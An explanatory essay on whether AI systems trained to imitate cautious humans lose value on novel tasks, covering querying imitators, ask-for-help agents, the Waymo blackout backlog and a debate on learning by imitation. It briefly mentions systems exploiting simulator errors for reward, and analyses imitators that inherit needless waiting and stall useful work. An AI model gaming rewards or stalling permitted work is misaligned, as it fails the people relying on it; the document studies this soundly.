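# What AI that imitates cautious humans gives up on novel, high-value tasks

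## What a deferential human imitator is, and the objection to it

Imitation learning methods train an AI system on records of what somebody did, so that the system acts as that person would have. The person or group whose actions were recorded is called the demonstrator. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the aim as approximating the demonstrator's policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A human imitator is an AI system trained to choose each action with the same probability as a human would.

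A deferential human imitator is an AI system that copies how people act and that waits, consults or gives up the decision in unfamiliar situations. It may defer because the people it copies do, or because its designers built it that way. Some designs, for example, hand the decision back when the system cannot tell what the person would do. Some AI safety researchers favour human imitators because a system that acts only as sensible people act should avoid the disasters they fear from systems that pursue a goal by whatever means work.

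The worry is that an AI system that copies careful people might slow down, as they do, when it meets something new. That would make it less useful, because much of what people hope to get from advanced AI, such as new science or help in a crisis, involves things nobody has seen before.

### One assistant, trained two ways

Suppose a chemist is trying to make new crystalline compounds. For two years, a program logs every decision she makes and the information she had at the time: earlier results, the reagents in stock, and the state of the current flask. At each point she might start a reaction, change a condition, repeat a measurement, or set the flask aside until a colleague has looked at the data.

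The simplest way to turn the log into an assistant is behavioural cloning. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, this method treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as the input and her recorded action as the right answer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, gives the usual measure of error, the negative log-likelihood:

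loss = −Σ ln π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is what she did at decision t, hₜ is everything that happened before it, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gave to her action. A decision adds 0.22 to the loss if that probability was 0.8, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. With enough data, the model gets the lowest total loss by matching how often she takes each action. If she repeats an ambiguous measurement three times in ten and otherwise continues without repeating it, the assistant will do the same.

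The formula has no term for whether the reaction worked, so the assistant learns to imitate a pause that wasted a week just as it learns to imitate one that prevented a fire.

An optimising system is built to maximise a score. The laboratory might award a point for each new compound whose structure it confirms, then use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training makes those that led to points more likely. The system could also use search, comparing the predicted scores of many plans before acting. Neither method copies the chemist's habits, so the system waits only where waiting raises the expected score, and it may find procedures that she would never have tried. It may also exploit a badly chosen score. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a system can earn high reward in a simulator through the simulator's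 errors and then achieve little in the real world.

Even leaving safety aside, optimising is not always the stronger choice. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that reinforcement learning often needs thousands or millions of steps, which is impractical if each step takes a day in the laboratory. *Physical AI* mentions tasks that systems trained on human demonstrations solved but the reinforcement-learning methods they were compared with did not. So an imitator's loss of usefulness has to be defined relative to other *available* systems, as the expected value lost because the imitator defers, delays or fails where one of them would have done the task.

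The chemist has real counterparts. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied the reaction conditions that chemists had chosen and found that human habits had skewed the record. Chemistry World reported that the team's models did better than models trained on larger sets of human-selected reactions. Some of that skew is sensible, since *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* describes the preference for familiar conditions and established protocols as a rational way to make success likely. These models predicted reaction results rather than imitating chemists, so the evidence is indirect. Still, it shows that a faithful copy of the log would contain a strong preference for familiar conditions.

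### Three ways to lose the value

Suppose the chemist encounters a class of compound that nobody has worked with. An AI that imitates her could disappoint the laboratory for three reasons, and people discussing the subject often treat them as one.

The demonstrator may be someone who waits, and the assistant may predict her perfectly. In the log, whenever a result puzzles her, she sets the flask aside and writes to a former supervisor. The assistant gives this a probability of 0.99 and does the same. Inherited deferral is waiting or consulting that the imitator reproduces because the demonstrator would do so. More data would not remove it, because it would only make the imitation more accurate.

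Robotics has a simple physical example of this. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that successful demonstrations often contain slight pauses before a difficult manoeuvre, and that robots trained on the unedited recordings pause at the same places, sometimes indefinitely. The paper traces failures in a variety of settings to this idling. The human pauses ended, which suggests that copying alone doesn't explain why some of the robots' pauses didn't. The rule for picking actions may be part of the cause. If "stay still" is the most likely action at every moment of a pause, a robot that always takes the most likely action never moves again, while one that samples from the human's probabilities eventually does. The paper allows for other causes, and a robot hand hovering over an object is very different from a scientist asking for a second opinion. But the paper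 does show that robots can learn hesitation from human demonstrations, and that they can hesitate for longer than the humans did.

Suppose instead that the demonstrator is decisive but hard to predict. She would know at once what to do with the new compound, but the assistant has no idea what she would choose. The drawback here comes from querying, which means handing the choice to the demonstrator because the imitator cannot tell what she would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a precise method. The imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well each has predicted her so far. It takes the few with the highest weights and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

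Suppose two leading models of her remain. One gives her a 0.7 chance of running the reaction and a 0.3 chance of stopping, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8. The minimums are 0.2 for running and 0.3 for stopping. They add up to 0.5, so the assistant interrupts her with the remaining probability of 0.5. If both models gave each action a 0.5 chance, the minimums would add up to 1, and the assistant would pick an action at random without interrupting her. Interruptions therefore require the models to disagree, and randomness in her choices isn't enough. More data about her can remove the disagreement.

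Or she may be bold, easy to predict and wrong. She runs reaction after reaction on the new compound, and none works, because neither she nor anyone else knows the right conditions. Her imitator runs the same reactions just as promptly and fails just as often. This is the skill limit, the bound that demonstrators' abilities place on an imitator's performance. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that an imitation learner "is not in general intended to outperform the expert", though they review exceptions that add a mechanism to refine what the system has copied. A version of the limit also applies to judging plans. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, an essay on having a learned imitation of a human supervisor approve an AI's plans, gives the example of an AI inventing new nanotechnology. The supervisor would not understand the terms in which the AI framed its plans, so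 an imitation of the supervisor could not help assess them.

The two causes need different remedies. A laboratory can cure inherited deferral by choosing bolder demonstrators or removing the pauses from the log, but neither step helps when the demonstrator does not know how to make the compound. In practice the causes will often occur together, because people commonly wait when they do not know how to proceed, so it is easy to misidentify why an imitator has stalled.

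### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined the idea in several posts on what he called AI control. In *Against mimicry*, he described a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A copycat will not plot to seize power unless its user would, and Christiano thought this was an unusually simple and robust way to rule out catastrophe. He also noted that a copycat is limited by its user's skill, but suspected that designers could get round this by having the AI imitate a person who already had the help of another AI.

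Christiano rejected plain copying for a different reason: a machine may be unable to do the task the way a person does. In his example, a human stacks blocks in 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; in the other 5% of trials the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the human does. If the robot fails with probability p, it does the same thing as the human with probability 0.05p, which is highest when p is 1. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Taken from the robot's behaviour to the human's, it is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the human never does that, but only ln(1/0.05), about 3, if the robot always fails. By both measures, the best imitator is a robot that knocks the blocks over every time. Christiano's provisional answer was to fall back on maximising something,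 such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano tries a fix in which the human deliberately works in a way the machine can copy. The resulting system can do a task only if the human and the machine can both do it the same way. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the system cannot move at all. The whole system also pauses from time to time, either at random or because a monitoring system flags a possible error, while a human overseer studies the situation.

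None of this is yet the complaint that imitators copy human caution. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) comes closer to the general worry about usefulness. Christiano noted that machine learning systems already routinely copied human labellers and translators, which did not trouble him much as a safety matter. His concern was that when developers scale these techniques up, "they may simply stop working", and developers would then replace or augment them.

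Michael Cohen, a co-author of the querying algorithm above, was more hopeful that imitation could be capable enough. His post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording what they type in response to what they see, training a system to imitate the group's policy, and running many fast copies of it. In the discussion under the post, he adds a rule for deferring. Before each action, the system estimates how much it would learn from watching the humans choose. If the estimate is above a set threshold, it lets them choose; otherwise, it does what it predicts they would do. Cohen writes that "in novel circumstances, the AI will defer to the humans" unless it is fairly sure that it has little to learn. He also grants that an idealised reward-maximiser with enough training would be far smarter than any human imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025) later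 argued in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would be unlikely to cause human extinction.

### Why today's language models are a poor stand-in

Asking a chatbot to do something new is a poor test of this objection, because a chatbot is not purely a human imitator. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, most of it written by people, which produces something close to a human imitator. They then train it further by reinforcement learning. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe the leading models of 2024 as reinforcement-learning agents kept close to a purely predictive "base policy" by a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty is large when the model gives high probability to an action that is very unlikely under the base policy. This sacrifices some performance, since the highest-scoring behaviour may be far from anything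 the base policy would produce, but it still allows much that no human writer would have done.

Developers add the second stage because it works. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes imitation as a way to get a model to succeed at a task at least some of the time. After that, he writes, the model does better by learning from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from a person's. For mathematical word problems, he says, training on worked solutions written by humans is the weaker method. This is a practitioner's summary, not an experiment, but it fits the skill limit well. Because current models go through both stages, their tendency to rush into an unfamiliar problem, or to hold back from one, might come from the human text or from the rewards. Neither behaviour therefore shows directly what a pure imitator would do.

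### The objection in steps

1. The tasks for which people most want advanced AI are novel: neither the training data nor human practice holds a close precedent. New science, crisis response and research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) are the standard examples.
2. On novel tasks, people tend to wait, consult others or stall.
3. A faithful imitator of those people does the same.
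4. So the imitator's losses fall where the value is highest.

The conclusion concerns which decisions lose value, so a low overall rate of deferral would not refute it. In an invented example, an assistant faces 95 routine decisions worth 1 unit each and 5 novel ones worth 50 each. If it defers only on the novel ones, and the delay ruins them, it defers on 5% of its decisions but loses 250 of the 345 units, or 72% of the value.

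Whether the tasks people most want done are novel depends on how finely they are divided into steps. The chemist's project has no precedent, but she has done nearly every step of it hundreds of times, and an imitator takes the steps one at a time. Close observation of research and emergencies could show how many of the choices lacked a precedent and whether the outcome depended on those choices.

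The claim about people is psychological, and experiments can test it by varying how unfamiliar a decision is while holding the stakes fixed. Case reports can also show what officials and engineers did when no procedure applied. The claim could be false, or true only of some people, since novelty might make others reckless.

Formal models and controlled tests of machine learning bear on whether the imitator copies the demonstrator's hesitation, which the argument cannot take for granted. If the training data contain no close precedent for a task, they also contain no record of the demonstrator hesitating over it. The imitator has to extrapolate from her hesitations elsewhere, and may do so badly. *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the system later meets. A plain behavioural clone might go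 ahead where the chemist would have stopped. An imitator built to query would ask her, but only one that generalises well would stop on its own.

Showing that this causes a real loss requires a comparison. If the imitator hands a decision back to the chemist and she answers within the hour, the laboratory loses at most an hour. And if she was right to wait, an optimising system with a well-chosen score would have waited too. The relevant evidence is what happened when people waited and when they acted, and how far AI systems that do more than imitate get with new research when allowed to try.

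## Formal models: how often an imitator that asks when unsure has to ask

An hour's delay matters much more if the assistant interrupts the chemist over every new compound than if it interrupts her twice a year. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al.) proves that an imitator can start out knowing nothing about its demonstrator, come to act as she does, and ask her less and less often. Earlier proofs about imitation covered only settings that restart, such as a driving task in which the learner gets a new car after every crash. This proof covers a setting without restarts, so it could apply to a laboratory where a ruined sample can't be recovered.

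### The algorithm, step by step

Each of the imitator's candidate models of the demonstrator starts with a prior weight. The list of models may be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to her choice and then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. Actions that the imitator chose itself don't change the weights, so it learns about her only when she acts.

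It then narrows the list to a top set, using a number α that its designers choose. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. With α at 0.1, only the top two stay, because 0.06 is less than 0.1 × 0.96. With α at 0.01, all four stay. A smaller α therefore keeps more of the low-weight models. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and queries with the remaining probability, as described earlier.

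Suppose an imitator has two equally weighted models of the chemist, who is choosing between running a reaction now ("act") and holding off ("wait"). The bold model gives "act" a probability of 0.9 and "wait" 0.1, and the cautious model gives the reverse. The lower probability for each action is 0.1. These sum to 0.2, so the imitator asks the chemist with the remaining probability of 0.8.

If both models instead give "wait" a probability of 0.9, the minima are 0.9 and 0.1, which sum to 1, so the imitator never queries. It waits nine times in ten because she would. This inherited deferral does not show up in a count of queries.

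In the example where the models disagree, suppose the chemist is in fact bold and α is 0.01. At the first query she acts, and the weights move to 0.9 for the bold model and 0.1 for the cautious one. The imitator's chance of querying her next time is still 0.8, because the minimum doesn't depend on how the weight is divided within the top set. A second "act" cuts the cautious model's weight to 0.012, just enough to stay in the set. A third cuts it to 0.0014, so the imitator drops the model and the queries stop. Even a bold chemist sometimes waits, so the process takes about four queries on average. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the cautious model would stay in the top set until she had acted fifteen more times than she had waited.

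### The theorems, with numbers put in

Write θₜ for the probability that the imitator queries at step t, |A| for the number of possible actions, and w for the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues is:

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The sum covers infinitely many steps, so it can be finite only if the query probability tends to zero. The total number of queries can still grow without limit. For example, if the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes of these probabilities would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and 20,000 in its first hundred million.

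In the two-model example, |A| is 2, α is 0.01 and w is 0.5, which puts the bound on the sum of cubes at 120 million. The actual sum is about 2.4. The bound guarantees an average query rate below 1% only after about 10¹⁴ decisions, which would take almost four million years at one per second.

The comparison is a little unfair, since the theorem has to cover every list in which the true model has half the weight, including lists much harder than a pair. But the bound also gets worse quickly as the true model's weight, w, falls. Since α should be well below w, the bound in effect grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w multiplies it by sixteen. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether a better rate is possible. The theorem therefore shows that queries eventually become rare, but gives almost no idea of when.

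Theorem 2 shows that the chance of the imitator ever discarding the true model is at most α/w, or 2% in the example. If the imitator were left with a single wrong model, there would be no disagreement to prompt a query, so it would never query again or discover the mistake.

Theorem 5 concerns events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator were in charge. At any single step where the true model is in the top set, the imitator is no more likely to choose a given action itself than she would be, and if it queries, she chooses. With the bold chemist, the imitator waits with probability 0.1 by its own choice and 0.8 × 0.1 through her, for a total of 0.18, compared with her 0.10. No action can be more than twice as likely as it would be with her in charge, and an action she would never take still has probability zero.

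Over many steps these factors multiply, and the guarantee weakens. Let p be the probability that the event happens within t steps if she does all the acting, let s be the bound from Theorem 1, and let X = t²s/(27p). With the imitator running and the true model in the top set throughout, the event's probability is at most

t²s / (ln X − 3 ln ln(1 + X^(1/3)))³

The bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With s at 120 million and t at 1,000, p has to be below roughly 10^(−21,400) before the bound falls below 1 and rules anything out. The theorem proves that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but it doesn't give engineers a usable safety margin.

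### A travel agent with three clients

A simulation by Cohen and colleagues shows more clearly what the algorithm does in an easy case. The demonstrator works at an expensive travel agency with three fussy clients. When one of them wants a restaurant, she tells her colleagues which of four features it must have: plenty of vegetarian food, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes, and a place that photographs well. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her behaviour. A client quits once the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own.

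Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 487 queries on average, and no client ever quit. It queried the demonstrator in 1.5% of all steps, and in about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps where a client appeared and there was a real decision to make. In the other steps, the models' predictions all match because there is nothing to do. Theorem 1 doesn't help predict these rates, because its bound for the simulation is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if the models start with equal weights.

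Even in this small world, the imitator probably asks more often in rare cases. One client appears in a quarter of the steps and each of the others in a sixteenth. If the imitator needed about the same number of questions to learn each client, it would ask for help on about 2% of the frequent client's requests and about 8% of each rare client's.

The list of models, though, already covers every client the agency will have and every taste they could have. The 4% therefore reflects only what it takes to learn which of several known possibilities is true, and it isn't an estimate for novel tasks.

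The theorems also assume that the true demonstrator is on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often infeasible, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. If every model on the list is wrong about the demonstrator in the same way, the imitator goes ahead without asking. The designers must also set α well below the true model's prior weight, which they can only estimate.

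To make the list broad enough to cover real people, Cohen and colleagues suggest including every program of a certain kind that could generate behaviour, and giving shorter programs more weight. There are more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a program that reproduced a chemist's behaviour would need far more than 100 bits. Nobody can track all those weights, so any practical version would have to approximate them, and the theorems do not cover the approximation.

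### Asking because nothing similar has come up

Benjamin Plaut and several co-authors avoid Bayes' rule because its calculations become intractable in complex settings. Their agents still keep weights on candidate models of the person they ask, but they decide whether a situation is too unfamiliar to handle alone by judging how far it is from situations where they have already received an answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces T situations in a row. Each action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent can ask a mentor to show what the mentor would do. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T situations without catastrophe minus the agent's own.

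The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose query rate falls to zero has regret that approaches 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

In a numerical example of their construction, a million situations are spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent can make 1,000 queries. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. Knowing which is safe in one section gives no clue about any other. The agent never queries at least 9,000 of the sections. Each of these is in effect a novel task, so the agent has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Its chance of surviving the million steps is roughly 1 in 75,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

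The agent can do much better if the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk no larger than a constant times the distance between the two situations. They also assume that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are not fatal. Their agent occasionally queries at random to learn what the mentor tends to do. It follows its prediction if the mentor has given the same answer in a nearby situation, and asks otherwise. Under these assumptions, both its regret and its query rate go to zero.

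*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that pursue rewards and whose actions change the world permanently. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the number of queries grows no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the formula gives about 32,000 queries for a million decisions if n is 1, or 3% of the decisions. The share rises to 53% if n is 10 and 93% if n is 100. With ten dimensions, the formula gives a query rate of 1% only after 10⁴⁴ decisions.

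These are upper limits, which Plaut and colleagues describe as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The agent starts from nothing and must cover the whole space of situations by asking. They expect that an initial set of recorded demonstrations, like the chemist's two-year log, could improve the bounds significantly. Such a log would help most with situations like those already in it.

Measuring distance is a harder problem. The agent must compute exactly how far the present situation is from those it has asked about, though it need not know how best to describe a situation. For example, the paper compares a 3 mm spot on an X-ray with a 3.1 mm one. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a bad measure of similarity. The chemist's assistant faces the same difficulty when two compounds differ by one atom and only one is explosive. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that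 perfect detection of unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a version of the problem closer to practice. In it, the agent never interacts with the expert during training and must decide when to hand over control in changed environments.

The two approaches can lead to different actions on the same new compound. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues runs the reaction without asking if all its leading models of the chemist predict that she would run it, however strange the compound is. Plaut's agent asks because the compound is far from anything it has asked about. The distance rule better suits anyone who wants the system to stop and ask in unfamiliar situations, but it causes more interruptions.

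### Where the remaining queries fall

Suppose two models of the chemist agree about every routine decision and differ only about a class of compound that has not yet come up. Each routine decision she makes multiplies both models' weights by the same number, so even a million of them leave the ratio between the weights unchanged. When such a compound arrives, the imitator is as likely to ask her about it as it would have been on its first day.

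A falling average query rate can hide this. In a hypothetical year of 10,020 decisions, 10,000 are routine and 20 are unlike anything before or since. The imitator makes 40 queries while it learns the routine decisions and none on them afterwards, but it queries with probability 0.8 at each novel decision, which adds 16 queries on average. Its overall query rate is below 0.6% despite the 80% rate on novel decisions. Theorem 1 limits how often this can happen, since every such query uses up part of a finite total. With the bound at 120 million, the limit is about 234 million such decisions, far more than any laboratory will face.

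Routine evidence does help if it reveals something general. A chemist who double-checks everything in ordinary work will probably double-check a new compound too, and a simple model of her would predict that. How much this reduces the number of queries depends on α and the prior weights.

In the version that gives more weight to shorter programs, each extra bit halves a program's weight. A model in which she "behaves as usual, except with this class of compound" fits the old records as well as the plain model, and its weight is lower only because of the extra bits needed to describe the exception. With α at 0.01, the top set keeps exceptions of up to about 6 bits. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, it keeps exceptions of up to about 46 bits, roughly the length of a six-letter word in plain text. By choosing α, the designers therefore partly control how often the imitator stops to ask about something new. A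 large α lets it extend her usual behavior to the new case, and a small one makes it query whenever there is a short description of how the case might differ. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed that simple unprecedented events keep occurring, so such cases will not run out.

Novel situations may also occur together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests caused a backlog, and the resulting delays added to the congestion. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars had little trouble at first but more as the blackout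 lasted into the evening.

The overload also affected Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the head of the city's emergency department, who said dispatchers had called the hotline 31 times and spent long periods on hold, including one wait of 53 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked to him like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

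Waymo's cars are not pure human imitators, and most of this information comes from the company itself, but the same queue arithmetic applies to an imitator that asks for help. If staff can answer 60 requests an hour and 40 arrive, waits are short. If 90 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 every hour, and after three hours a new request waits an hour and a half. Such a short surge would hardly change the average number of requests per hour over the year.

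One message could answer all the cars, because they were all asking about the same thing. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights don't have to contact a remote worker. A laboratory running a hundred copies of the chemist's assistant could share her answers among them in the same way. Someone would still have to recognise what the questions had in common, and sharing answers works only for novel situations that resemble one another.

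### What an answer is worth

In the model of Cohen and colleagues, a query takes no time, because the demonstrator is always available and chooses an action within the same step. The theorem about unlikely events also assumes that an action has the same effects whoever chose it. A slow demonstrator breaks that assumption. If the chemist takes a day to reply and the sample decays overnight, "run the reaction" has a different result when she chooses it than when the assistant does, and the query count doesn't include the loss from the delay.

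Some queries also burden the person more than others. Cohen and colleagues cite Hoque and colleagues (2021), who noted that people often find it easier to answer several questions in a row than to deal with scattered interruptions. Hoque and colleagues' system therefore starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and keeps asking until the error falls below a lower one. It makes more queries in total but interrupts the person less often. Minimising the number of queries could therefore be the wrong goal. A chemist, for example, might well prefer an hour of questions on Monday to one question every morning.

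*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask. The agent can either do nothing, which always scores zero, or carry out a policy that works in familiar conditions. Carrying out the policy can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent learns about the policy only by using it.

If most situations are close to familiar ones, Liaw and Plaut's agent can learn safely by acting in those first. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent cannot tell a world in which acting always gains 1 from one in which acting is disastrous, and a single trial might be ruinous. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the best strategy is then to do nothing at every step. If acting would in fact have gained 1 each time, the agent loses everything it could have gained. This result is the closest formal counterpart to the complaint about novel tasks.

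Much of that conclusion comes from how outcomes are scored. Liaw and Plaut cap the gains and leave the losses unlimited because, they argue, a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit. That seems right for surgery but less obviously right for a discovery worth thousands of ordinary results. And in a crisis that gets worse by the hour, doing nothing should score below zero because the delay causes harm.

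The demonstrator may also be available but know no more than the imitator. Some models exclude this case by assumption. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), the expert is always right, each call has a fixed cost, and all the questions come from one unchanging distribution. *Ask to Learn* (2026) works out how to reach a target accuracy with as few queries as possible, but its target allows for uncertainty that no query can reduce.

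*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that remember a user's preferences, finds that when an agent must choose between two possibilities, asking is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of error exceeds the answerer's by more than the penalty for asking. Suppose the assistant would be wrong 30% of the time and the penalty for asking is equivalent to a 10% chance of error. Asking a chemist is then worthwhile if she is wrong 5% of the time, but not on a new compound, where she is wrong 25% of the time.

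A learner can also need more queries when the expert is unsure. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that tries to identify the expert's most favoured action from noisy answers. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the expert's two likeliest answers, and the paper's limit on the number of queries includes every round in which that margin is small. If the chemist leans towards running the reaction by 55 to 45, the learner needs on the order of a hundred answers to be reasonably sure which way she leans. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, more complicated classes of expert require more queries even if the expert is never unsure.

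An imitator of the kind Cohen and colleagues describe stops asking earlier, because it aims only to reproduce how often she gives each answer. Its models need only predict the same 55 to 45 split in her answers. The imitator is then as uncertain as she is about a question that she cannot answer well either.

Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which an agent eventually does as well as possible even though its mentor does not. The result requires that the mentor take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one, and that the world have a finite number of states. The agent pursues reward and uses the mentor to find out what is safe to try. A pure imitator has no reward from which to learn which of the mentor's actions was best.

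A pure imitator that keeps asking a hesitant demonstrator what to do learns to hesitate without asking. Suppose the assistant asks the chemist about a strange compound, and she sets the flask aside. It asks about the next one, and she does the same. After enough of these answers, every model left in the top set predicts that she will wait. The assistant then rarely asks, as Theorem 1 requires, and sets nearly every flask aside without consulting her.

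## Whether an imitator can discover what no person knows

Suppose the chemist doesn't set the strange compound aside. She works on it for six months, misreads her early results, gradually works out why the usual conditions fail, and eventually makes it. When she started, nobody knew how to make it, including her. An assistant trained on her earlier log has examples of how she acted before she learned this. How much the skill limit matters depends on whether the assistant could go through the same six months of work and also end up making the compound.

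Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an imitator couldn't discover what no person knows. He argued this in a 2025 exchange with Cole Wyeth, who was proposing a safety plan built on imitation, and at greater length in 2026. He thinks copying a person at one moment doesn't copy how the person learns over months, so a pure imitator gives up a great deal of capability.

### Copying a learner without the learning

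Byrnes's examples of learning are programs that change their own weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. The deep Q-network (2013) learned Atari games by playing them, and AlphaZero (2017) learned board games by playing against itself. Both started from random weights and kept improving without an expert to copy. Byrnes thinks people learn in a broadly similar way.

Suppose designers train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict each next move of a deep Q-network as it learns the game Breakout over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by making the moves it predicts. Byrnes expects it to play much as the Q-network did. He doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays better than anything in its training data, as the Q-network might have.

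His reason is that a frozen transformer is limited in what it can compute. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would consider every possible program, work out that the moves came from a deep Q-network with a certain update rule, and keep running that program. A real transformer can only learn the closest approximation that its layers can compute. The teacher improved by updating its weights many times, with each update building on the last. The transformer's weights are fixed, so it has to reproduce the effect of all those updates in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its input. Byrnes grants that this can work for a small number of updates. For millions, he thinks the only practical way to find out what the teacher would learn is to run the learning algorithm itself, and then the system is no longer just imitating.

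When a model imitates people, the argument depends on how much time they have to learn. A language model might well reproduce what a person would think of in one minute, because nobody learns much in a minute. Byrnes thinks it can also imitate someone who has just spent a month on introductory category theory, but he doubts that it can imitate the month of learning in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has invented yet.

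One commenter replied that this is a complaint about transformers, since a network that carried a large enough memory from step to step could in principle learn for as long as it ran. Byrnes agreed in principle but doubted that training would ever find such a network at a reasonable cost. His claim is therefore a forecast about engineering, which a new kind of network could prove wrong.

### From 2500 to 3500

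In the exchange with Wyeth, Byrnes proposed a test. Engineers train AlphaZero at chess until its rating reaches 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop. They turn the versions saved along the way into training data that shows an ordinary neural network how a player rated 1000 became one rated 1001, and so on up to 2500. Then they freeze the network, allow it no self-play, and see whether it can continue the improvement to 3500.

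A gap of 1000 rating points means the stronger player should score about 99.7% of the points. The imitator would therefore have to become so strong that its best teacher could hardly ever draw against it. AlphaZero could reach that level by playing millions more games, but Byrnes felt very sure that the imitator couldn't.

Wyeth agreed at first. Byrnes then asked why science should be different, since an imitator would have to extend human learning about a subject such as nanotechnology from today's partial understanding to a complete one. Wyeth answered that he hadn't realised the test was meant to cover future imitation methods. He thought those could pass, as long as the imitator had the same chess simulator as AlphaZero and played about as many games.

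That is a different test, because Byrnes's imitator gets no new information about chess after its weights are frozen, whereas Wyeth's plays, sees who wins, and improves as its teacher would. Another participant sketched how a language model might do this for Go. A Go board has 361 points, so a position with a value estimate for each point takes a little over 700 tokens, the units in which a language model reads text. A model that can read 200,000 tokens at once has room for more than 200 positions. It could write out likely moves and what follows from them, correct its earlier estimates, and train on the corrections. That training would change the model's weights, which are frozen in Byrnes's test.

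Wyeth's underlying reply was that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person would learn too. This is true by definition. If the chemist would act differently in month five because of what she found out in month four, an assistant that wouldn't do the same is not choosing actions with her probabilities. They disagree about whether anyone can build an assistant that learns as she does. In 2026 Wyeth described a possible method. Designers start with a family of learning algorithms broad enough to include the way people learn. Training picks the algorithm that best matches human behaviour, and the finished system then uses that algorithm to update itself.

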